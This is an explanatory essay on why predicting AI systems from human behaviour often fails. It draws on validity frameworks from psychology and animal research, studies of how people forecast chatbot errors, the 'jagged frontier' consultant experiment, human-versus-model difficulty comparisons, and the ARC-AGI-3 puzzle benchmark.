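# Cases where human behaviour mispredicts AI system behaviour

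## What it takes for human behaviour to predict an AI system

People who build and use artificial intelligence (AI) systems have to guess how a system will behave on tasks it has not yet faced, and they very often guess from what a person would do. They reason that if people who do A also do B, an AI system that does A will do B too. This inference can fail. For example, Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, mentions machines that solved college-level mathematics problems easily but could still fail on 1+1+1+1+1+1+1, a sum that a person who can solve such problems would surely get right.

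Success at one task is good evidence of a person's other abilities. Mercier (2026) found that participants accurately predicted another individual's arithmetic performance from limited information. Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* gives a version of the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that one sophisticated performance is a fair sign of many other abilities in a human, but no sign of general competence in a machine. The claim about machines is probably too strong as a blanket rule, since nobody would bother with these systems if one success were no evidence of the next. But the argument raises the question of why different abilities go together in people.

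Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, worked out an answer for psychological tests. They used the word "construct" for an attribute that psychologists postulate in people and expect test performance to reflect. Saying that someone has the attribute means that the person will, with some probability, act in manner Y in situation X. Their example is a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. Anyone can use that correlation to forecast palm sweating in that situation without knowing what the test measures. A counsellor who has to forecast how a student will behave in a new situation has no such correlation. The counsellor must infer the behaviour from an attribute, "anxiety proneness", and needs separate evidence that the test measures it. In the example, the scores also correlate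 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. They hardly correlate with social class or vocational aims, which counts against the alternative explanation that the test measures academic ambition.

Cronbach and Meehl called the set of laws around a construct a nomological network. For a psychological test, the evidence for those laws comes from observations of people. Anyone who uses the laws to infer one thing about an AI system from another is assuming, without having checked, that they also hold for the system.

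### Three kinds of validity

Researchers who study mental illness in animals have had a version of this problem for decades, because they use one species to predict another. In *The validity of animal models of depression*, Willner (1984) judged 18 models by three standards.

A model has face validity if the animal's state outwardly resembles the human condition, ideally in several respects and without features that patients never show. Construct validity concerns the theory behind the model. The animal's behaviour and the patient's symptom should be the same underlying phenomenon, and the symptom should have an established connection to the disorder. A model of depression has predictive validity if it identifies all the treatments that work in patients and no others, and ranks drugs by strength in roughly the order that doctors see. Only six of the 18 models potentially had all three kinds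 of validity.

Belzung and Lemoine (2011), in *Criteria of validity for animal models of psychiatric disorders*, report that Willner took construct validity from Cronbach and Meehl. Belzung and Lemoine rearrange the scheme into five main criteria: the choice of species and strain, how the illness develops, mechanistic validity, face validity and predictive validity. Mechanistic validity means that the same cognitive or biological process is at work in the animal and the human. They want it judged separately from face validity because a mechanism has visible effects only through its interaction with many others, so the same fault can produce different symptoms in two species. They also hold that the circumstances should mean the same thing to the animal as to the human, but need not be physically alike. For example, a cat may frighten a rodent as a white bear frightens a person.

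The forced swim test shows that a test can be strong on one of the three validities and weak on another. Roger Porsolt and colleagues developed it in the 1970s. An experimenter puts a rat or mouse into a container of water that is too deep to stand in and has no way out, then times how long the animal floats motionless. The animal swims and struggles at first, then floats more and more of the time. Animals given an antidepressant beforehand float less. Porsolt's group called the floating "behavioural despair" because they assumed the animal had given up hope of escape.

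The test predicted drug potency fairly well. Willner calculated a rank correlation of 0.58 between a drug's potency in the test and its potency in the clinic, and no other model in the review showed a significant correlation. The test also produced many errors: stimulants, antihistamines and opiates reduced floating too, and three effective antidepressants failed to reduce it in rats. Willner granted the test "some small degree" of face validity, since floating looks a little like the passivity of some depressed patients, but concluded that no construct validity could yet be claimed for it.

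Later work has cast more doubt on the construct. Molendijk and de Kloet (2021), in *Forced swim stressor*, call "despair" an anthropomorphic reading of floating and collect evidence that floating is a way of coping that saves energy. Animals that already know the test float more, and in one experiment floating rats sank less readily than swimming ones. Researchers still scored floating as depression-like behaviour in 58% of the 212 papers that Molendijk and de Kloet sampled from mid-2018 to mid-2020.

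In Britain the Animals in Science Committee's *Forced Swim Test Report* (2023) advised the government to reject the test as a model of depression, but accepted that it may be justifiable as a screen for new drugs. In March 2024 the Home Office stopped granting licences for its use as a model of depression, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Animal Experiments* (2025). The committee called the screen a "black-box test" because nobody understands why it works. It could therefore miss an effective drug that acts in a new way, and scientists have to check the test again for each new kind of candidate. A model with predictive validity but no construct validity can be relied on only for the kinds of case that somebody has already checked.

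### The human as the model

*Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder* quotes the psychiatrist William McKinney's definition of an animal model as an experimental preparation in one species for studying phenomena in another. When someone predicts an AI system from human behaviour, the human takes the animal's place as the model, and the AI system is what the model stands for. The *human reference* is the human behaviour from which the prediction starts.

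The same three kinds of validity apply to using human behaviour to predict an AI system. A human reference has face validity when the system's output looks like a person's, such as a fluent paragraph or a correct examination paper. It has construct validity when whatever links A to B in people is also present in the system. It has predictive validity when the system goes on to do B. If the system does something else, the result is a *misprediction*. Systems that learn from human writing easily produce output that looks human, so face validity is not a good basis for predicting what they will do.

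AI researchers have begun to use this vocabulary. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models (a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) and found that 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, points out that validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores and not to the test, so giving a human test to an AI system changes what the scores could mean.

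Construct validity does not seem to require that a system work the way people do. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, call the insistence that it must "mechanistic chauvinism". They argue that a program with a general method for addition can add even if no human ever used that method, whereas a program that looks up sums in a memorised table cannot, because it fails on any sum outside the table. They consider the objection that human thought is the only proper yardstick because it is the only undisputed example of language-driven thinking. They answer that human abilities are a sensible place to start looking but a poor list of requirements. This seems right for prediction as well. The step from A to B holds only if the system's own way of doing A extends to B. A method very unlike any human one could meet this condition, but human behaviour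 cannot show whether it does.

It is easy to confuse what a person would do (the human reference), what people expect an AI system to do, and what the system does. A pocket calculator shows the difference. A person who could multiply eight-digit numbers instantly could also hold a conversation, so going by the human reference, a calculator should be able to converse too. It can't, but no one is surprised, because no one expected it to. Surprise is therefore a measure of people's expectations, which are a subject of study in their own right. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) studies them as such. The human reference shapes expectations through *human projection*, the assumption that what is hard, easy, similar or preferable for people is also so for an AI system. People hardly project onto a calculator at all, though they project a good deal onto a chatbot.

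A comparison between people and an AI system can also be wrong about the people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", which means scoring nonhuman performance against an exaggerated view of human competence. If no one has measured what people do on a task, the human baseline is a guess.

### How a language model produces an answer

Much of the recent evidence concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text. The network assigns probabilities to possible next tokens (chunks of text, often several letters long), and training adjusts the settings to make the token that actually came next more probable. Developers then train the model further on examples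 of good answers and through reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The finished model produces an answer by generating one token, adding it to the text so far, and repeating.

A prompt is the text the model works from, which includes the question and any instructions, examples or earlier conversation. Training has normally ended by the time anyone uses the model, so everything specific to the occasion has to be in the prompt. Small additions, such as two or three solved examples, can change the result a great deal.

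A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical results showing that a standard language model cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass through the network, and that each written step extends what it can compute. Developers train reasoning models to make use of this, partly by rewarding correct answers to problems with checkable solutions. A user or developer can also limit the length of the chain, and the same model can fail a problem with a short limit and solve it with a longer one.

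### Performance and competence

That last fact makes it hard to infer inability from failure. Firestone's article is about this problem and uses a distinction that Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when someone prompts it to show that knowledge. Native English speakers know the grammar, but limits on memory and attention sometimes make them say "swimmed", and make them lose track of sentences with too many nested clauses.

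Developmental psychologists allow for obstacles that can hide a competence. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't expect them to fall. Yet they stare for longer when researchers show them an object floating unsupported, which suggests that they do expect objects to fall but have poor control of their hands. Allowing for such obstacles can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among humans and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax, which made it much safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for it.

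Firestone calls comparisons of this sort "species-fair" and describes three ways to make them: put human limits on the machine, put machine limits on the human, or give each a version of the task that suits it. Research on object recognition illustrates the third. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy collapses when the patch is below a critical size. The accuracy of image-recognition networks declined gradually on the same patches, and the researchers inferred a fundamental difference. But the patches had come from experiments on people. When another group let the networks select their own patches, the networks' accuracy also collapsed suddenly.

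With language models, the prompt can make a comparison with people unequal. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in heavily nested sentences. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen ran the models again with a few examples in the prompt, they did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than anyone had tested on humans. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance almost entirely to a model's successes and take its failures at face value.

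Some failures, though, do reflect a lack of competence. Firestone's example of a difference that remains in a fair comparison is judging whether two shapes are the same, a task that people find trivial but on which nine image networks scored at or near chance. The original study attributed this to the networks passing information only forwards. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, later reported from their own tests of visual reasoning that feedback might not be necessary. So even a fair test tells us much less about later systems than about the ones tested. A model's hidden competence also doesn't help a user who gets a wrong answer, so users need to forecast performance under the actual conditions of use. Competence matters to the developer because it indicates whether changing those conditions would help.

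### Four questions for a misprediction

To learn from a case in which human behaviour gave the wrong forecast, one has to know which people and which system the researchers compared, under what conditions, and whether they measured the human behaviour or assumed it. One also has to know which kind of validity failed besides predictive validity, which fails by definition in a misprediction. A surface likeness may have misled people, or a test may not have measured in the system what it measures in humans. The cause may lie in the form in which the input reaches the system, in its training, in the test conditions, or in a method that works in one case but does not extend to another.

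The last question is whether the failure persists. AI systems change within months, and a weakness seen in 2023 may be gone by late 2026. Developers may have trained the newer model on the exact task the older one failed, in which case it does B for reasons unrelated to its doing A. The improvement alone therefore doesn't show that B can be inferred from A in an AI system as it can in a person.

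## Forecasting AI success from what people find hard

Someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot with a task rarely has a record of how it did on similar tasks, but usually has some idea of how hard the task is for people. A problem that most adults get wrong seems riskier to hand over than one that a child could do. The forecast is that AI systems fail more often where people fail more often. Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people forecast this way and whether the forecasts come true.

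### Ability and difficulty

The analysis starts from a model of how people judge each other, called the Ability Model. In this model, each person has one level of ability, θ, in a domain such as school mathematics, and each problem has one level of difficulty, δ. The chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Designers of standardised tests use models of this kind to score pupils.

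The model also describes what a forecaster can learn from a single result. Suppose a strong pupil solves 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak pupil solves 80% and 10%. The strong pupil is six times as likely as the weak one to solve a hard problem but only slightly more likely to solve an easy one, so a correct answer is much better evidence of ability when the problem is hard. A wrong answer is stronger evidence of weakness when the problem is easy, because the weak pupil is ten times as likely as the strong one to fail an easy problem but only about twice as likely to fail a hard one.

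This reasoning is sensible for people, but a forecaster may misjudge how difficult a problem is for an AI system. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that the forecaster uses a weighted average, λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI system), where λ, from 0 to 1, is the degree of human projection. A forecaster with λ = 0 relies on the system's own pattern of errors, while one with λ = 1 relies only on human difficulty and will treat one mistake on a child's problem as strong evidence that the system is bad at the whole subject.

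### 414 school problems

Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test for pupils between fourth grade and the end of high school. They paid adults online to solve them, gathered about 40 answers per problem, and measured its difficulty for people by the share of wrong answers. In August 2023 they gave each problem once to ChatGPT 3.5. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, but its errors were not correlated with human difficulty. It failed about one in five of both the easiest and the hardest problems, a pattern that none of the human test-takers showed.

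They then asked 911 people to forecast ChatGPT's success on these problems and a separate group of 222 to forecast a random person's success, with a small payment for accuracy. For every ten-percentage-point increase in human difficulty, forecasts of a person's success fell by about 6.5 points and forecasts of ChatGPT's success by about 3.2. People gave ChatGPT around a 90% chance of success on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. Their average forecast for ChatGPT, 80%, was almost exactly right, but they were wrong about which problems it would fail.

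Much of the gap between the gentler slope for ChatGPT and the slope for people seems to come from forecasters thinking ChatGPT is better at maths. Dreyfuss and Raux checked this by looking at the tenth of forecasters who were most optimistic about other people. The slope in that group was -0.35, close to the -0.32 for ChatGPT. The gentler slope therefore isn't good evidence that people doubt whether human difficulty applies to ChatGPT.

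People revised their forecasts after a single result in the way the Ability Model predicts. Participants saw whether ChatGPT had solved one easy or one hard problem, then revised their forecast of its success on a different one. They raised the forecast more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one, and lowered it more after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one, though difficulty mattered less after failures.

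The human reference lacked construct validity here. The share of adults who get a problem wrong reflects things like half-forgotten schooling and carelessness, which may have no counterpart in a language model. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that a problem's resemblance to the model's training text would be a better guide. They also say that their results describe an old model and that they are making no general claim about AI and human difficulty. A current model would presumably solve nearly all of these problems, leaving very few errors to forecast.

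### Learning from experience

Using AI does not always correct people's wrong forecasts about it. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that someone who predicts AI success entirely from how hard people find tasks will not settle on using AI for only one kind of task, even when that is the best policy. For example, a manager who uses AI only for hard tasks sees it outperform people on them, concludes that it is more capable than they are, and gives it the easy tasks as well. A manager who is too pessimistic to try AI sees no results from it, so the pessimism can last indefinitely.

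One experiment used two sets of problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy was therefore to use people for easy problems and the AI for hard ones. Participants made 60 practice choices, seeing the result of each, then made a single choice about who would solve ten more problems of each kind. For some, the AI was called "Morgan" and had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For others, it was described as a "black box". In the Morgan group, 55% chose the best policy and 34% gave both kinds of problem to the AI. In the black-box group, 73% chose the best policy and 15% gave both kinds to the AI.

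Those figures come from only 117 people. In an earlier sample of 309, the black-box presentation also reduced over-adoption but did not make the best policy more common, apparently because many participants misjudged how hard the two sets were for people. Dreyfuss and Raux labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" for the smaller sample. More than half of the Morgan group still chose the best policy, so sixty rounds of feedback are enough for many people to learn not to rely on human difficulty, at least when the tasks are already sorted into two coloured sets.

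People also project similarity, which Dreyfuss and Raux examined in a field study with ParentData.org, a parenting website. The site's chatbot, Dewey, matches each question to a stock of prepared questions and returns the answer that human staff approved for the closest match. When the match is bad, the user gets good advice about something else. A parent who asks for the best brand of car seat might get advice on where to install one, or advice on baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could conceivably mistake the question for one about installation, and would hardly mistake it for one about baby food.

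Dreyfuss and Raux found pairs of real errors that parents rated as equally useless but not equally reasonable. They showed 905 current or expecting parents three good answers followed by two reasonable or two unreasonable errors. Unreasonable errors lowered people's estimate of the chatbot's accuracy by 80% more than reasonable errors did. Of the parents who saw unreasonable errors, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Within three weeks, 1.3% and 3.3% respectively had used it, but that is about 6 and 15 people, so the difference in link requests is more reliable.

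It is a little less clear here than in the maths experiment whether the parents were mistaken. An odd error would be a bad sign in a human adviser. It is weaker evidence that Dewey's other answers are bad, because Dewey's errors come from a matching score that only partly agrees with human ideas of similarity, and most of its answers were very useful. But the parents had seen five answers and did not know how the matching worked.

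### From one answer to the next

The Ability Model is a guess about the rule that people follow. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) tried to measure the rule directly. They call it the human generalization function. It takes what a person has seen a model get right or wrong and returns that person's belief about how the model will do on another question.

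Vafa and colleagues asked survey participants to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, nobody did. Seeing a model answer a question about a sitcom, for example, does not affect what people expect of its arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a program to pick pairs likely to change people's beliefs, and collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks.

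People's inferences were fairly regular. BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned from these judgements to predict which pairs would change someone's mind. Given one pair that did and one that did not, it ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a baseline that used only whether the first answer was right. Its predictions also indicated that people revise their beliefs more readily after a wrong answer than after a right one.

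These inferences matter because people use them to decide what to ask. When people choose the questions, a model can get a larger share wrong than another model does, even if it can answer everything the other can and more. This can't happen on a benchmark, where both models get the same questions. Vafa and colleagues give an example with two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker model can do nothing else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who tries the weaker model discovers its limits and asks it only arithmetic, so every answer is right. A user who tries the stronger model sees it do multivariable calculus, infers that it can do all of mathematics, and asks it single-variable questions too. If the user asks the three kinds of question equally often, a third of the answers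 are wrong.

The stronger model also gives that user correct answers in multivariable calculus, so the user isn't necessarily worse off with it. Whether the trade is a bad one depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Vafa and colleagues build this into their score. For each question a model gets right, it scores b, the probability that people gave to its being right. For each question it gets wrong, it scores α(1 − b), which is higher when people were more doubtful. The weight α corresponds to how sure a user must be before relying on an answer, with the threshold equal to α/(1 + α). At a threshold of 50%, α is 1 and right and wrong answers are weighted equally, while at 99%, α is 99.

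Of the eight models scored, GPT-4, the most capable, came first at the 50% threshold with 0.569 and last at the 99% threshold with 0.379. Alpaca, a small and much weaker model, came last at 50% and first at 99%. At the 99% threshold, the questions a model gets right barely count, so its score depends on how doubtful people were about the questions it got wrong. People are less doubtful after seeing a correct answer, and GPT-4 gives more correct answers than the others, so its remaining errors probably fall where people have come to trust it.

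The claim that more capable models do worse when mistakes are serious needs better evidence. Vafa and colleagues surveyed people about unnamed, hypothetical models, then used the fitted BERT model to estimate what they would have believed after watching real ones such as GPT-4. At the 99% threshold, all eight scores lie within 0.013 of each other, and they come from only 500 sampled pairs of questions. The argument about chosen questions is only arithmetic, so it does not depend on the ranking.

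### Choices with no right answer

When someone asks an AI system to invest money or make a donation, there is no single correct answer as there is in mathematics, and success means choosing as that person would. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked 300 Americans in January 2025 to make nine economic choices with small real stakes, and then to forecast the average choice of an AI chatbot acting for a busy human user. The chatbot was GPT-4o, though participants did not know this. The table gives the averages for five of the choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

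| Choice | People's own choice | People's forecast for the AI | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens wagered out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling the stake | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, but the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess at two-thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 |

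He and colleagues put each forecast on a scale where 0 is the average human choice and 1 is GPT-4o's. The nine forecasts fell between 0.08 and 0.20. In eight of the nine choices, people shifted their forecasts in the right direction, but not nearly far enough. In the ninth, a 100-token wager, they expected the AI to bet slightly more than people do, but it bet far less.

Participants' forecasts also leaned towards their own preferences. Participants who gave a stranger ten tokens more than average predicted that the AI would give about three and a half tokens more. The pattern also appeared on a giving problem they had never faced themselves, so they were not just repeating their earlier answers. People who used AI more often did not project their own preferences noticeably less or forecast more accurately.

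In a follow-up experiment, He and colleagues asked another 300 people to forecast other participants' choices. These people leaned towards their own preferences about as much as the first group had, but their average forecasts were much better. They forecast that others would give away 24 tokens out of 100, and the true figure was 20. Both groups seem to have relied on their own preferences, which works tolerably well for forecasting people because people are, on average, like the forecaster.

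The result may not hold for models that reason before answering, because He and colleagues had GPT-4o name its choice immediately, without a chain of thought. The researchers also note that newer models may come closer to what people expect. They think people's tendency to expect a model to share their preferences will last longer, since people with different preferences cannot all be right about the same answer.

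In their theoretical model, bringing an AI system closer to human preferences on every problem can leave its user worse off. This can happen to someone who underestimates the gap between the system's choices and human ones. When the gap is very large, even this person sees that delegating is a bad idea. If developers then narrow the gap somewhat, the person starts to delegate, although their own rough guess would still have served them better.

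### The jagged frontier

The best-known field evidence that AI ability does not follow what people find difficult comes from a study of management consultants. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) gave realistic assignments to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short course on writing prompts. The study first circulated as a working paper in September 2023 and used GPT-4 as it was that April (Harvard Business School, *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work*, 2026).

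About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market through 18 subtasks, from brainstorming to writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks and worked 25.1% faster. Human graders scored their work 5.7 if they had not taken the course and 5.9 if they had, compared with 4.4 for consultants without GPT-4. The other half had to solve a business problem using figures and interviews. Among those without GPT-4, 84% reached the correct answer, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the course. The write-ups from both GPT-4 groups still scored higher for coherence.

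Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed both assignments to be similarly complex for a consultant. They call the boundary between tasks where AI helps and tasks where it hurts a "jagged technological frontier", because tasks that look equally difficult to people can fall on either side of it. *Jaggedness* has since come to mean a profile of strengths and weaknesses that differs markedly from the human one.

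The experiment shows that jaggedness exists and that professionals can fail to notice it in their own field. It can't show how common jaggedness is, because the researchers ran repeated pretests until they were satisfied that the business problem was beyond what GPT-4 could do without human guidance. They also measured people working with AI. These consultants could have ignored GPT-4 and solved the problem themselves, as 84% of their unaided colleagues did, so the drop from that figure combines the model's errors with the consultants' willingness to accept them.

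### Where human difficulty does predict

The time a task takes people has predicted AI success well on software tasks, although human difficulty has otherwise looked like a poor guide so far. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had skilled people complete tasks that took them anywhere from seconds to many hours, and gave the same tasks to language models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the models of the day almost always completed tasks that took people less than four minutes, and completed fewer than a tenth of those that took people more than about four hours. The logarithm of the human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in the models' average success. The length of task that the best models could complete half the time had been doubling roughly every seven months, so the four-minute and four-hour cut-offs went out of date quickly,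 but the relationship between human time and model success is harder to dismiss.

Human difficulty predicts AI success on software but not on school mathematics, perhaps partly because METR measured how long people took, while Dreyfuss and Raux measured how many people failed. A four-hour task generally involves more steps than a four-minute one, and each extra step is another chance for a person or a program to go wrong, even if the two work differently. The range of difficulty probably matters too. The METR tasks differ in length by a factor of thousands, and almost any sensible measure of difficulty will separate a one-line fix from a day's engineering. It is much harder to predict which of two school problems a model will get wrong. METR also averaged over many models, which smooths out the oddities of each one.

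In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared several families of language models on question answering. They found that questions which are easier for people are also easier for the models, so human difficulty partly predicts AI success. But they found no level of difficulty so low that the models made no errors, or only errors that a human supervisor would catch, even when the models were made larger and trained to follow instructions. The larger, more heavily trained models also declined to answer less often than early ones had, and gave plausible wrong answers more often.

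In *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a Universitat Politècnica de València press release about this research, researcher José Hernández-Orallo describes a mismatch between how the models perform and how difficult people perceive the tasks to be. This is compatible with the finding that questions people find easy tend to be easier for models too. That tendency helps predict where most errors will fall, but someone who wants to hand over easy tasks without ever checking them needs a range of tasks with no errors. A human colleague would usually have such a range, but Zhou and colleagues found none for the models.

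### Measurements on recent models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that human difficulty moderately tracks the errors of newer models in most test sets not designed around AI failures. *HUME* (2025) compared people and models on tasks used to test text embedding, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. Across 19 combinations of task and language, the rank correlation between human and model performance averaged 0.52, and for GPT-5 it was 0.47. A correlation of 1 would mean that people and models ranked the tasks identically. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) reports that sentence structures that confuse people also confuse language models. The match was closest for sentences whose opening misleads the reader, and the larger models differed more from people on sentences with one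 clause nested inside another.

*The Shared Word* (2026) reports a similar tendency for Dutch word puzzles. The researchers grouped the puzzles by how many of three human attempts had succeeded, and model accuracy generally rose with the number of successes. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized model, solved 18% of the puzzles with no successful human attempts and 47% of those with three. For a model as strong as GPT-5.6 Sol, human failure on a puzzle is weak grounds for expecting the model to fail. It solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles with no successful human attempts, and the researchers could find no single reason why.

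Other studies found factors that make tasks harder for models but not for people. In a set of Japanese quiz questions, *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) found that models were much less accurate when the answer had no Wikipedia article of its own, while people did about as well on these questions as on the others. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) studied language models that mark pupils' short written answers, and found that how much human markers agreed with each other on a question did not predict how much the models would agree with them. Human markers tend to disagree over ambiguous answers and vague marking schemes, whereas the models often had trouble with children's spelling.

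The clearest result on current systems is from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026), which found that models tended to be more accurate on the kinds of problem that people found harder. The team wrote short problems in text and pictures that ought to be easy for anyone, had four people attempt each one, and tested 18 models released since July 2026. People were least accurate on mathematical and rule-following problems (76%) and most accurate on problems that involve looking at a picture (84%). The models had the opposite order, from 98% on the mathematical problems down to 83% on the pictures. Across 19 finer categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was -0.64. People had most trouble with logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest categories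 for people, but among those where the models were least accurate.

A negative correlation is worse than no correlation for anyone who forecasts from human difficulty, because the forecast would be backwards. But the way Kelly and colleagues selected problems could produce much of the negative correlation they found. They kept a problem only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once. To make a good model fail at logic, a problem writer probably has to write something intricate, which people will also find hard. An ordinary photograph of overlapping keys may be enough to make the model fail at vision. The human and model figures also cover different sets of problems, because the team dropped the ones that people found hard before testing the 18 models. Kelly and colleagues therefore compare only the order of the categories.

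There does seem to be a real difference between symbolic and visual problems for models. A longer chain of thought helps a great deal with symbolic problems but very little with visual ones. Kelly and colleagues measured how often models got every attempt right across four closely related versions of a problem. With more reasoning, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical problems, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. People can count a few mugs on a table without any deliberate reasoning.

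The same data show more exactly what Zhou and colleagues had found two years earlier. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18, was right on 97.8% of single attempts. On problems that take a person about a minute, human difficulty would therefore have predicted its average success well. But it had only a 92.4% chance of getting all four versions of a problem right, four times each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0% on the same two measures. Some of its failures were refusals, but most were wrong answers. Within the final set, problems that all four people had solved were no easier for the models than problems that only three had solved.

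The errors also did not spread as the Ability Model would predict. A person who fails a problem is likely to fail it again with the names changed. But when one of the leading models failed one version, it usually solved the other three on every attempt. Different models tended to fail on the same version. In one group of four spatial problems, 15 of the 18 models failed one version, which accounted for 78 failed attempts, compared with 11 for the other three versions combined. So some problems may well be difficult for AI systems in a way that is fairly stable across models. Someone looking for a problem that is difficult for a new model would probably do better to check where other models have failed than to ask how many people can solve it.

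## Puzzle games that people solved and leading models failed

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on puzzle games that members of the public had solved without instructions, although it had already settled the cycle double cover conjecture, an old open problem in graph theory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports both results. Human behaviour would not predict this combination, since a mathematician who can settle an old conjecture can surely work out what some coloured squares do when someone presses a key. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% on the games four months later, after OpenAI had traced part of the July failure to the software that ran the test.

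### Learning a game without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released the games in March 2026 as ARC-AGI-3. The two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks used static puzzles, in which the test-taker saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to infer the rule that turned the first grid of each pair into the second. ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, each played on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help.

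Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that the designers relied only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and agents with goals. They left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green meaning "go". The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and in later levels the player has to combine what they have learned.

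A model scores (h/a)² on each level, where a is the number of actions it needs and h is the median number taken by people who finished the level. A model that needs twice as many actions as the median person scores 25%. The ratio h/a is capped at 1.15, which limits how much a lucky shortcut on one level can offset low scores on others. The test ends a model's attempt once it has taken 5h actions.

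Later levels carry more weight. In a game with six levels, the first contributes 1/21 of that game's score and the last contributes 6/21. The overall score is the average across games. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time before each one.

### What "humans score 100%" meant

The foundation announced that people could solve 100% of the games while leading models scored below 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out at launch that people and models were not scored on the same scale.

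The 100% human figure came from a test centre in San Francisco, where about ten members of the public with no special training tried each game. They received a fee for the session plus $5 for each game they solved. A game qualified for the benchmark if at least two of them completed every level on their first try. The foundation revised or dropped games that failed this standard, so the figure was guaranteed in advance and means only that every game had at least two solvers.

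Individual testers did much worse. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten testers who tried one game solved it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. The private games, which ARC Prize uses for official scores, are harder for both people and AI.

A model's score compares a single system with only the people who finished the level, so testers who got stuck don't affect the baseline. OpenAI used the foundation's records of play to estimate that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games under the formula used for models.

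The 48% estimate may slightly understate what people can do. Testers could play for 20 minutes, but the median failed attempt lasted under six, and earning $5 per solved game gave them a reason to abandon hard ones. Still, 48% is a much better human reference than 100%, and it leaves a large gap to explain, since the models of the time scored less than 1%.

### From below 1% to 100%

The best model in the technical report, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. A model could get that score by matching people on the first level of about one game in ten and achieving nothing else. Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%.

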